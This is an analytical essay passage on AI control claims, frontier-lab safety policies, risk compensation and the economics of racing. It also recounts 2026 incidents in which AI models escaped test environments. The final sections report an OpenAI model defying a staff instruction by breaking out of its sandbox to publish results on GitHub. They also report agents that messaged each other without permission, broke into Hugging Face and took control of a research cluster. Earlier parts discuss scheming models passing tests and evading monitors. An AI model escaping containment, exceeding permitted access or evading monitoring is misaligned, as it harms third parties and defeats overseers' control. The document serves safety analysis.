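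This wording makes adequate safeguards a necessary condition for deployment, and a control claim can help to meet it when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. OpenAI doesn't promise to deploy a model once the safeguards are good enough. But people can take a requirement as a promise, and staff who have spent months building the required safeguards may expect a release in return.

People at OpenAI also have to decide what "sufficiently" means. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends the level and type of safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Accounts differ on who does the underlying work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness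 team the month before, but OpenAI says the team remains.

In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Three months later it announced a rewrite. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had concluded the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. News coverage up to December 2026 shows no sign that OpenAI has published the new version, so the 2025 text remains its public rule.

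OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do. This was one cause of the rewrite, and the same mistake could undermine any rule that begins with a capability threshold. OpenAI says it adapts its safeguards to each model's capabilities, surroundings and level of risk. That saves effort on weak models, but a wrong estimate of a model's capabilities can lead the company to choose the wrong safeguards.

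### A stop that doesn't need an argument

OpenAI has adopted a working rule that depends less on anyone's judgement of a safety case. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that alerts about likely violations of a critical security boundary go to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule covers reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It also covers all use of Astra with tools.

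Under this rule, the people who want to continue a project must show that the alert was wrong, whereas usually the people who want to stop it must show that it is dangerous. This makes the rule harder to argue around than a requirement that risks be "sufficiently minimised". But only an alert can trigger the rule, so if the monitor misses an attack, the rule won't cause a pause.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light, so with the half hour for checking, an agent could continue for about an hour before being paused. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI can now stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. Nearly all the delay would then come from noticing the problem and deciding whether it is real.

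### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines that apply earlier than most deployment rules. It states that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The company is still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into rules.

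The proposed wording would therefore make documentation a condition for training. A team can document a monitor with a 10% miss rate just as thoroughly as one with a 1% miss rate. To prevent a dangerous run, the rule would also need a standard for the documents to meet and someone with the power to reject those that don't meet it.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three main defences: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. OpenAI suggests that developers track whether models recognise tests, and that they set thresholds that would block further progress. It also proposes an alert system that can automatically pause a run before it causes harm. A threshold fixed in advance is harder to get around than a general judgement, as long as the people who want the run to continue can't change it.

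OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A control claim about training may not carry over to deployment, because a model in training works in an environment the company built, whereas an internal assistant works on the company's real systems.

### Why OpenAI relies on containment first

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards for a model from research to release. During research, the company contains the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. During internal deployment, the company tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. After release, the company tries to prevent misuse by customers and misaligned behaviour by the model. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage.

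OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring while it is uncertain about a model's alignment. This is sensible because there is little evidence of how a new model behaves early in training, and a sandbox can limit the damage whatever the model's goals are. But a fully contained model is of little use to employees. IT之家 reports that staff can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and internal systems, and that OpenAI then depends more on alignment, live monitoring and other safeguards built into its systems.

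The formula for the risk from scheming shows how much protection a developer can lose by relaxing safeguards on the basis of misleading tests. In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to keep the total risk at or below 0.1%. While it thinks there is a 20% chance that the model schemes, it can accept safeguards that fail 0.5% of the time. If test results lead it to lower that estimate to 2%, it can accept a failure rate of 5%, and so give the model much more freedom. But a scheming model might have passed those tests by behaving well. If the chance of scheming is still 20%, the total risk with the weaker safeguards is 1%, ten times the developer's limit.

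A developer therefore needs a safety review before advancing. A control claim is one reason the developer can give in that review, and it counts for less as the evidence of alignment improves. To keep the main advantage of control, the developer would have to show that the remaining safeguards could still stop the model if the alignment tests were wrong.

IT之家 reports that OpenAI expects its safety-case process to slow down releases but give it more confidence in moving forward safely. A good safety case should do both. This also bears on the licensing effect, because a wrong safety case would still delay the release and raise the company's confidence without making the release safer.

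In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* again described basing training and deployment decisions on many kinds of evidence: tests, observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments, and attempts by other AI agents to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI plans to make these attempts a core source of evidence for its safety cases, partly because they test whether its safeguards would still detect and contain the model. It also warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

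OpenAI would like a stricter rule for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would focus on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Something close to a control claim would then be a requirement for building a model at all. The rule would also reduce the competitive pressure that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its old commitment. But it is only a proposal, and its effect would depend on who decided whether monitoring was reliable.

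### Google DeepMind's milestones

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses alert thresholds, which are test results suggesting that a model may be approaching a dangerous capability. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes the framework's rule that when a model reaches a threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. This wording requires an approved plan, which could include a control claim. The reviewers then decide whether the company has to stop anything.

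Google DeepMind's AI Control Roadmap of June 2026 ties safeguards to what a model can do. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*, the roadmap has four levels of detection and three of response. The detection level rises with a model's ability to evade monitoring. Google DeepMind now reads its agents' written reasoning, but if models learn to conceal their reasoning or to think without writing, the company will also have to analyse their behaviour and inspect their internal workings. The response level rises with the damage a model could do. Staff can review minor, reversible actions afterwards, but the company has to block something like a major cyberattack before it happens.

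The two scales indicate different safeguards. An agent that hides its intentions but can only draft documents calls for better detection, though not necessarily a faster response. An agent with access to critical systems calls for a fast response even if its reasoning is transparent. A single "risk level" would obscure this difference and might lead a company to choose the wrong safeguard.

Each milestone makes a certain kind of safeguard necessary, at least as engineering advice. The difficult case is a model that reaches a milestone before the matching safeguard is ready, because a roadmap doesn't by itself oblige anyone to withdraw the model while engineers build the safeguard. The company also has to notice that the model has reached the milestone. This is hardest when the milestone is the ability to evade monitoring, since a model with that ability may be able to hide it. Google DeepMind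 could reduce the danger by installing each safeguard well before it expects to need it.

### Who can withdraw a model

Deployment rules need to give someone the power to stop a deployment. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, examined this by applying three safety methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a generic developer. They pieced this developer together from public documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that one named role can approve a model for temporary use before an audit ends, but no public document names the role that would withdraw it.

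A rule that looks strict can fail if it requires the audit before permanent use but not before temporary use, because the model is already in use when the result arrives. Employees may depend on it by then, and after a bad result someone would have to take it away. If nobody clearly has that job, temporary use may continue. The researchers also found no one named as having the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model, or as responsible for keeping the access rules up to date.

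The analysis shows that outsiders can't identify whom to hold responsible. It doesn't rule out that someone at a given company would act, because it covers how companies describe their oversight, and a company may have given these jobs to someone without saying so in public.

Safeguards can also weaken after a sound decision to deploy. The researchers warn that staff may remove monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real, let exceptions to access limits accumulate, and leave review requirements unchanged while the amount of AI-written code grows. Each choice can seem reasonable because false alarms waste time and people trust a system that has caused no trouble. But the fact that a rule has caught nothing is poor evidence that it is useless. If a certain kind of sabotage occurs once in 100,000 sessions, a rule that always detects it still has a 90% chance of catching nothing in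 the first 10,000. A developer should test such a rule on planted examples before removing it.

Replacing the model causes a similar problem. The new model behaves differently as soon as it is deployed, but the monitor still applies rules written for the old model until someone updates them.

Human review may also be less independent than a safety case assumes. When an agent submits code, it explains what it did and why, and reviewers tend to accept the stated intention. Over months, reviewers also come to judge what is normal partly by the agent's own code and tests, so its blind spots can spread into the checks meant to catch them. The researchers' assessment may be too optimistic for a scheming model, because one of the methods assumes that everyone in the system is doing their best under pressure, whereas a scheming model would be deliberately undermining its controls.

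### What California requires for internal use

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which outsiders are least able to observe, and to report on it in quarterly summaries. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers point out that public documents don't name who inside the companies performs either duty.

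OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets this law and the European Union's rules. It applies to models the company has deployed externally. In some cases it also covers internal models, for risks that result from a model getting around oversight. Control claims address these risks, so the law gives developers a reason to write such claims down even for models they never release.

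SB 53's duties to assess and report don't specify how good the safeguards must be. A developer could meet both duties while reporting that an internal model's safeguards were weak. Reporting could still restrain a company, because officials who receive a worrying summary can ask questions, and managers may not want to sign one.

### The rules compared

The table classifies each rule by its wording, which may differ from how the company applies it.

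| Rule | Role of a control claim | Who decides | What evidence is needed | What forces a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4) | One reason among several | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Trust | A strong argument against sabotage, as a recommendation; a published weighing of risks and benefits | For highly capable models only: no strong argument while clearly ahead, or weaker precautions than rivals that all have strong ones |
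| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025, rewrite pending) | A way to meet a necessary condition | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | Inadequate safeguards at the High threshold (deployment) or the Critical threshold (also development) |
| OpenAI's training guidelines and alert rule | Part of documentation that OpenAI wants to make necessary | Safety, security and research teams, for alerts | Structured documentation, ideally a safety case | An alert that staff can't show to be false within 30 minutes |
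| OpenAI's staged review | One reason among several, with more weight while alignment is uncertain | Safety reviewers at each stage | Evidence on alignment, containment and monitoring | Failure to pass the review keeps the model at its present stage |
| Google DeepMind's framework and roadmap | Part of a response plan; safeguards matched to milestones | Bodies such as the AGI Safety Council | Tests of dangerous abilities, including evasion of monitoring | An alert threshold forces a review; any halt depends on the response plan |
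| California's SB 53, for internal use | Part of a required risk assessment | The developer | An assessment of catastrophic risk and quarterly summaries | The duties to assess and report don't force one |

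## When reassurance leads to riskier deployment

A company's rules show where a control claim can clear a model for deployment, but not whether the deployment leaves people safer. That depends on how much the safeguards improve compared with how much more the company lets its models do. A simple formula makes the comparison:

expected harm = exposure × chance of a harmful attempt × miss rate × damage

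Exposure is the amount of work a developer gives its models, such as the number of tasks in a year. The chance of a harmful attempt is measured per task, and damage is the average harm from an attempt that succeeds. Better control lowers the miss rate, but the licensing effect can raise any of the other three. A developer that trusts its safeguards might give an agent more tasks, use a model that is more likely to misbehave, or give it access to systems where sabotage would do more harm.

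### The break-even point

Suppose the other three factors, multiplied together, grow by a factor of g. Then:

new harm ÷ old harm = g × (new miss rate ÷ old miss rate)

Total harm therefore falls only if g is less than the old miss rate divided by the new one.

In a hypothetical example, an agent does 10,000 tasks a year and attempts something harmful in one of every 1,000. Each successful attempt costs $1 million, and the existing safeguards miss half the attempts. The developer installs better safeguards and believes they miss only 10% of attempts, but they actually miss 25%.

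| | Attempts | Miss rate | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old safeguards | 10 | 50% | $5 million |
| New safeguards, same use, as the developer believes | 10 | 10% | $1 million |
| New safeguards, same use, in reality | 10 | 25% | $2.5 million |
| New safeguards, triple the use, as the developer believes | 30 | 10% | $3 million |
| New safeguards, triple the use, in reality | 30 | 25% | $7.5 million |

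The developer thinks it can triple the agent's work and still cut harm by 40%, because its break-even point appears to be five (50% ÷ 10%). The real break-even point is two, so tripling the work raises harm by 50%. Harm rises only because false security and the licensing effect occur together. Either one alone would have left harm lower than before.

A developer can use the same condition to decide how good its evidence has to be. To triple the agent's work without raising harm, it needs a true miss rate below about 17% (50% ÷ 3). A test with a best estimate of 10% and an upper limit of 20% doesn't establish that.

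Small changes can also use up the margin without anyone noticing. Suppose one team doubles the number of tasks, another switches to a model that is 50% more likely to attempt harm, and a third grants access to systems where an attack does 50% more damage. Together they multiply harm by 4.5, which is within the limit of five that the developer believes it has but more than double the real limit of two.

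The break-even point depends on the ratio of the two miss rates, so an error that affects both in the same proportion doesn't change it. If the true rates were 60% and 12%, the break-even point would still be five. A strategy that the red team never found is a worse problem, because it may defeat both the old and new safeguards. If 10% of attempts used such a strategy, and it always worked, the miss rates would be 55% and 19%. The break-even point would fall to 2.9, and tripling the agent's work would slightly increase total harm.

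The formula also assumes that the developer keeps using the agent after catching it. If the developer withdrew the agent permanently at the first catch, the expected number of successful attempts would be m/(1 − m), where m is the miss rate. This is one success at a 50% miss rate and a third of one at 25%. Tripling the agent's tasks would barely change either figure, because the developer would withdraw the agent before it reached most of them. A shutdown rule that the developer actually follows therefore removes much of the danger of expanding use, but not the danger of giving the agent access to something more valuable.

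### What the developer would have done otherwise

Comparing harm before and after an expansion doesn't show how much of the change is due to control. That depends on what the developer would have done without the better safeguards. The table assumes that the developer has tripled the agent's work and that the true miss rate is 25%.

| Without the new safeguards, the developer would have… | Harm without them | Harm with them | Effect of the new safeguards |
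|---|---|---|---|
| tripled the agent's work anyway | $15 million | $7.5 million | $7.5 million less |
| kept the agent's work as it was | $5 million | $7.5 million | $2.5 million more |
| not used the agent at all | $0 | $7.5 million | $7.5 million more |

So control licenses nothing if competition would have forced the expansion anyway, and everything if the agent would otherwise have stayed switched off.

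Usually nobody knows what the developer would have done without the safeguards, but a probability is enough to judge whether control lowers expected harm. Suppose the choice without the safeguards is between the full expansion and no use at all. Control then lowers expected harm if the chance of full expansion without the safeguards is greater than the new miss rate divided by the old one. That threshold is 50% here, and it would be only 20% if the developer's own estimate of the miss rate were right. If the alternative to the full expansion is keeping the present level of use, the threshold is 25%.

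A delay combines these cases. If the developer would have waited six months and then expanded with the old safeguards, control causes $3.75 million of harm during the first six months and prevents as much in the next six. After the first year, control has prevented more harm than it caused. But if the developer would have spent the six months building much better safeguards, control might never prevent enough harm to offset the early harm.

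Some theorists think competition will usually force firms to deploy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence and finds a "suicide region", where competitive pressure makes them deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to be worse off. A firm that waited would leave the prize to a rival and still share in any catastrophe. In that region, firms would deploy even with weak safeguards, so the reassurance of strong safeguards can't be what leads them to deploy.

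*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified AI race adjusted their choices to their opponent's last move, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This suggests that a company's position in the race could affect its decision as much as its safeguards do. But players in a game have no safety staff, regulators or customers, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real company would deploy anyway.

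It is also convenient for a company to believe that it would have deployed anyway. This may be true of each company but still misleading about the industry as a whole, because each company adds to the competitive pressure on the others. If confidence in control persuades one developer to move faster, its rivals may follow, and each can then truthfully say that it had no choice. A study of any single company would miss this licensing effect, which would appear in the speed of the whole industry.

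### How people respond to safer technology

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, an effect known as risk compensation. Later studies of NASCAR racing found especially strong compensation, but many studies in other fields, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's work, found little or none.

The break-even condition shows what these findings would mean for control. Suppose exposure grows in proportion to the improvement in the miss rate raised to some power e, which economists would call an elasticity. If the miss rate falls by a factor of five, as the developer in the example believes, the results are:

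| Response (e) | Growth in exposure | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | none | 80% less |
| Partial (0.5) | 2.2 times | 55% less |
| Complete (1) | 5 times | no change |
| More than complete (1.5) | 11 times | 124% more |

The developer expects a fivefold improvement in safety, so tripling the agent's work would offset only part of it (a value of about 0.7). But the real improvement is only twofold, so tripling the work more than cancels it. Evidence that people usually offset only part of a safety improvement is therefore less reassuring when they overrate the safety measure.

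How much people compensate for added safety seems to depend on how much the danger was holding them back. A racing driver gains a lot from going slightly faster, so he has a reason to speed up in a safer car, while an airline passenger gains very little from a more reckless flight. Aviation probably saw both high and low compensation at different times. If planes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first machines, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes in total. Making planes safe enough to be useful must therefore have led to more crashes at first, but once flying was common, further improvements mostly saved lives.

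AI agents may be at the earlier stage. Companies would like agents to do far more than they now allow, and distrust is one reason they hold back. Better control could lead to a large expansion where distrust is the main obstacle, but it would lead to only a small one where the main obstacle is cost or agents aren't good enough at the work.

Cars and planes also differ from AI in who suffers when something goes wrong. A reckless driver may die in the crash, so drivers have a strong reason to be careful. A developer would suffer only part of the harm from a serious AI accident, so it has less reason to stop expanding deployment once the total harm outweighs the total benefit. Risk compensation also takes time, because people have to notice that a technology has become safer and change their habits. A developer may look careful for a year after installing a monitor and then gradually relax,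 and by then few people will connect the change to the monitor.

### What competition does with a safety gain

Economic models of AI competition assume that firms trade safety against performance, and that a more capable system is more likely to win the race. When researchers make every system safer, a firm can keep its current performance at lower risk, or improve performance while keeping its current level of risk. A firm worried about its rivals will be tempted to improve performance.

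*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a model by Trager, Bova and colleagues, describes how competition can completely cancel out a safety gain. But firms already near the limit of what they can build have little room to improve performance, so the safety gain remains. Safety research may therefore do the most good among firms that care little about safety, because they are already going as fast as they can. Among fairly careful firms, a small improvement may just encourage less care, and only a large one is sure to help.

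In the same model, a safety improvement can make matters worse than no improvement, but only if it works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule decides who wins. The web app's creators consider this highly unlikely in practice. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which models races between states, finds that when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer.

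Control weakens as models improve, so it doesn't work at every level of performance. A developer that understands this has less reason to treat good control of today's agent as permission to build a much stronger one. But a developer that wrongly expects its safeguards to keep working would take the extra risk without the protection. If many developers make this mistake, the unlikely case in which reassurance leads to riskier deployment becomes more plausible.

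Other models suggest when the temptation is strongest. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. Learning about a rival can calm such a race if the two sides discover they are far apart, or intensify it if they discover they are close. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), the effect of cheaper inputs such as computing power depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with more of them. Cheap monitoring might similarly free up resources, which a company could spend on either safety or performance. In a more recent model of firms racing towards general AI, summarised by UChicago Harris, whatever a firm spends on moving faster is unavailable for safety.

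Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much racing between labs might affect the risk of catastrophe in the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main example, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on the computing power they devote to capability research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If every lab instead had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the example's normal share, the chance would fall only to about 54%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from someone else's illustrative scenario, so these figures aren't forecasts. They show how a large safety effort could help and still leave most of the danger in place.

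In Gan's model, a lab keeps delaying as long as another month would reduce the danger enough to justify falling behind its rivals. Gan holds safety effort fixed in the main analysis, but the same reasoning suggests how control could speed up a race. If better safeguards halved the danger at every stage, a month's delay would prevent only half as much danger while the reward for getting ahead stayed the same, so labs would have reason to go faster.

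Better safety research doesn't necessarily end a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that risk a shared disaster whenever the leader's technology gets ahead of a rising safety threshold. Even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing at full speed is still a stable outcome under some conditions, because neither firm gains by slowing down alone.

None of these models is specifically about control, and all assume that firms calculate their interests fairly well. They are more useful for identifying when a safety gain is likely to be lost than for estimating how much of it a real company would lose.

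### Failure postponed until it is worse

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures might be harmful even if they work and nobody overrates them. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

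Their argument about AI has four premises. First, a serious safety failure will eventually happen (they suggest defining this as one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths). Second, the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be. Third, safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure. Fourth, we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse. It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures.

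In the harm formula, a lower miss rate delays failure, but the damage a failure would do grows in the meantime. The outcome depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts, as an invented example shows. Suppose a failure would do 2 units of damage in the first year, doubling every year after that, and development stops after the first failure. Weak safeguards allow a 50% chance of failure each year, and strong ones allow a 10% chance.

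| Length of the dangerous period | Expected damage, weak safeguards | Expected damage, strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 7 years | 7.0 | 15.1 |

Over seven years, strong safeguards more than double the expected damage, even though they have a 48% chance of preventing failure. The argument can therefore hold even when failure is far from certain. Over three years, however, the same safeguards cut the expected damage by more than half. Control's defenders mainly want it for a short period, in which early AI systems help to make later ones safe. The upper rows of the table apply if that plan works, but the climbers' logic applies if the danger keeps growing indefinitely.

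Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply, including the optimistic one that safety will improve faster than danger grows. They answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires precision that destruction doesn't. They also argue that if AI strengthens both protection and attack, protection will sometimes fall behind by chance, and each lapse will be more dangerous than the last.

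Others reply that the first failure isn't all that matters. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. We should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be the larger one on the town. Cappelen and colleagues accept this when the later attacks will happen regardless. They doubt that AI is like that, partly because safety measures could bring the worst disaster forward. If AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, and developers will reach dangerous systems sooner. This is the licensing effect across a whole industry, though they offer it as a possibility and give no evidence of its size.

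The reply most relevant to control is that we can reduce the damage of a failure. The paper casts doubt on this too, since a measure that limits damage may also delay failure or make its timing less predictable. But it makes an exception for measures like handles fixed to the rock face, which could be a good idea overall because they would help the climber get higher and also give her something to grab when she fell. A monitor that only delays sabotage is like chalk, whereas strict limits on what an agent can reach are like the handles, because they also reduce the damage when the monitor fails. The comparison favours limits on access over monitoring, but only if the company doesn't loosen those limits as it grows more confident.

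A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper objected that it overlooks the main safety measure many people advocate, pausing or halting development. That is a good objection to any claim about AI safety in general, since a pause doesn't make an eventual failure worse. But it doesn't defend control against the paper's argument, because control is meant to let development continue.

The published debate mostly concerns a companion paper, *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, which examines the ways humanity might survive advanced AI. Svarc (2025) argues in *Defending Alignment* that they haven't shown that extremely powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. If he is right, the first premise, that a serious failure is certain, loses much of its support. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that humanity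 could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than we are, and point out that they are considering failures over thousands of years. That timescale strengthens the first premise, because some failure is much more likely over such a long period, but it weakens the third, because a monitor installed this year can hardly be responsible for how powerful AI is in a thousand years.

Wei Dai made a more practical version of the argument in November 2025, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Some safety problems are obvious to company leaders and policymakers, who are unlikely to allow deployment until someone has solved them. Others are obscure, and leaders may deploy without noticing them. Solving an obvious problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. He thinks making an obscure problem obvious is almost as good as solving it.

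Control fits this description fairly well. Any manager can understand the risk that an agent might leak company secrets, and a low miss rate looks like a solution. The persuasive but wrong research that worries Wentworth is much harder to notice. If worry about leaks was the only thing delaying a deployment, solving that problem could expose the company to such research.

Dai's argument depends on leaders refusing to deploy when they can see an unsolved problem. One commenter doubted this, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought that with the right incentives, people can be very good at not noticing obvious problems. If they are right, solving obvious problems does little to speed up deployment, because those problems weren't delaying it.

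Another commenter was suspicious of any argument against doing something good because other people might respond badly, and said the usual answer is "good things are good". Dai replied that people who advance AI capabilities could say the same. He is right that the slogan would justify too much, but it's a useful reminder that the burden of proof is on people who object to control measures on these grounds. Catching a harmful action has a direct benefit, while the harm from licensing riskier deployment depends on a prediction about how companies will behave.

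### Control together with a pause

Some critics would be more comfortable with control if its advocates also worked openly for a pause on building superintelligence. They think control helps only if several other things go right, and that having time to solve the harder problems is one of the most important. The harm formula partly supports them, because a limit on exposure and damage stops a developer from cancelling out the safety gain by expanding deployment. In the first example, a rule that kept the other three factors from more than doubling in combination would have prevented any rise in harm, even though the developer was badly wrong about its miss rate.

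The limit would have to apply widely. When one lab in Gan's model adopts the slower pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow down only partway, and the danger falls much less than under a common rule. He applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord's audits could reduce risk by improving safety work, but it doesn't limit speed, so each company would still gain as much from going faster as before.

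Redwood Research replies that it has never proposed control as the whole plan. In a 2024 essay, it urged developers to hold off on building wildly superintelligent AI for as long as weaker systems could do the critical work, and suggested that the public ask this of them. Another defender of control would support a pause but expects control to be useful with or without one, since researchers would still want AI systems' help during a pause and would need to know those systems weren't sabotaging the work.

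This answers the charge that control's advocates have no other plan. It doesn't remove the licensing effect, because a company can adopt the monitoring and ignore the advice to hold off. But refusing to develop control until governments agree on a pause would also be risky. If companies went ahead anyway, the developer in the example would cause $15 million of harm a year instead of $7.5 million. Holding control back would reduce expected harm only if the developer were more than 50% likely to leave the agent switched off without it.

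## What developers did in 2026 when controls failed

Events at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show what real companies do when a safeguard fails, which economic models can't. Several times that year, their AI models left test environments that the companies believed were closed, or used internet access that nobody knew they had. Some broke into other organisations' systems. The companies then paused and restarted training, restricted one release and held another back.

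### A model withdrawn and restored

In the spring of 2026, some OpenAI staff were using an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems that the company's usual tests before deployment hadn't revealed. During one experiment, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its closed environment, where earlier models had given up, and published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The task's written rules said to post there, and the model followed them despite the staff's instruction.

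This is close to the leak Korbak used as his example of what a control safety case should rule out. OpenAI quickly took the post down, but others had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries in a public contest cited it. The results were harmless, but an equally quick response would have come too late if the model had published a valuable secret.

OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then retested the model in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged that the ones they missed were all of low severity. One of these was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine,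 but it timed out and did nothing. If OpenAI rated the command as low severity because it timed out, the rating is a poor guide to how much harm a similar miss could do.

OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. The company says it has also adjusted the monitor to interrupt people less often without weakening it.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after celebrating the same model's success in mathematics. But OpenAI did withdraw the model, which no law had required. An OpenAI employee known as Roon wrote that the company had taken down "a well loved system" even though this set back its own progress. That is some evidence that OpenAI will give up a useful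 model when a safeguard fails, although it comes from an employee.

### The Hugging Face breach

The day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious failure. Its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had checked the test's closed environment and believed the agents couldn't reach the internet. It ran them without the safeguards in its customers' versions because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

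The table's dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the June alert comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet | One OpenAI team noticed in late May, but the leaders who later handled the problem didn't learn how serious it was |
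| 27 June | Exchanged messages without permission | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but the test continued |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI opened a security investigation and began repairs |
| 8 July | Regained internet access | OpenAI finished rebuilding the service and restarted its hacking tests |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI didn't notice |
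| 16 July | Began moving through OpenAI's own network again (13–19 July) | Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate, stop the tests and trace the breach to its agents |

The agents had first reached the internet 54 days before OpenAI understood what was happening. The problem was visible for most of that time, since a team had seen it and a monitor had flagged part of it. A control evaluation would probably have counted the June alert as a success because the safeguard detected the misbehaviour, but the alert prevented nothing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

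OpenAI's restart on 8 July is the clearest example of false security in the episode. The company had blocked one known weakness and rebuilt the service, and it considered that enough to resume testing. The agents were back on the internet the same day. Engineers who distrust a repair until it has run for a long time would have expected trouble, but the people in charge of the response didn't know that the agents had been exchanging messages, or understand what the agents' internet access meant for containment.

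OpenAI had monitors that could have caught the agents sooner, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. OpenAI now believes the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the breach. In a later experiment, using the public version's standard instructions and software cut the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold.

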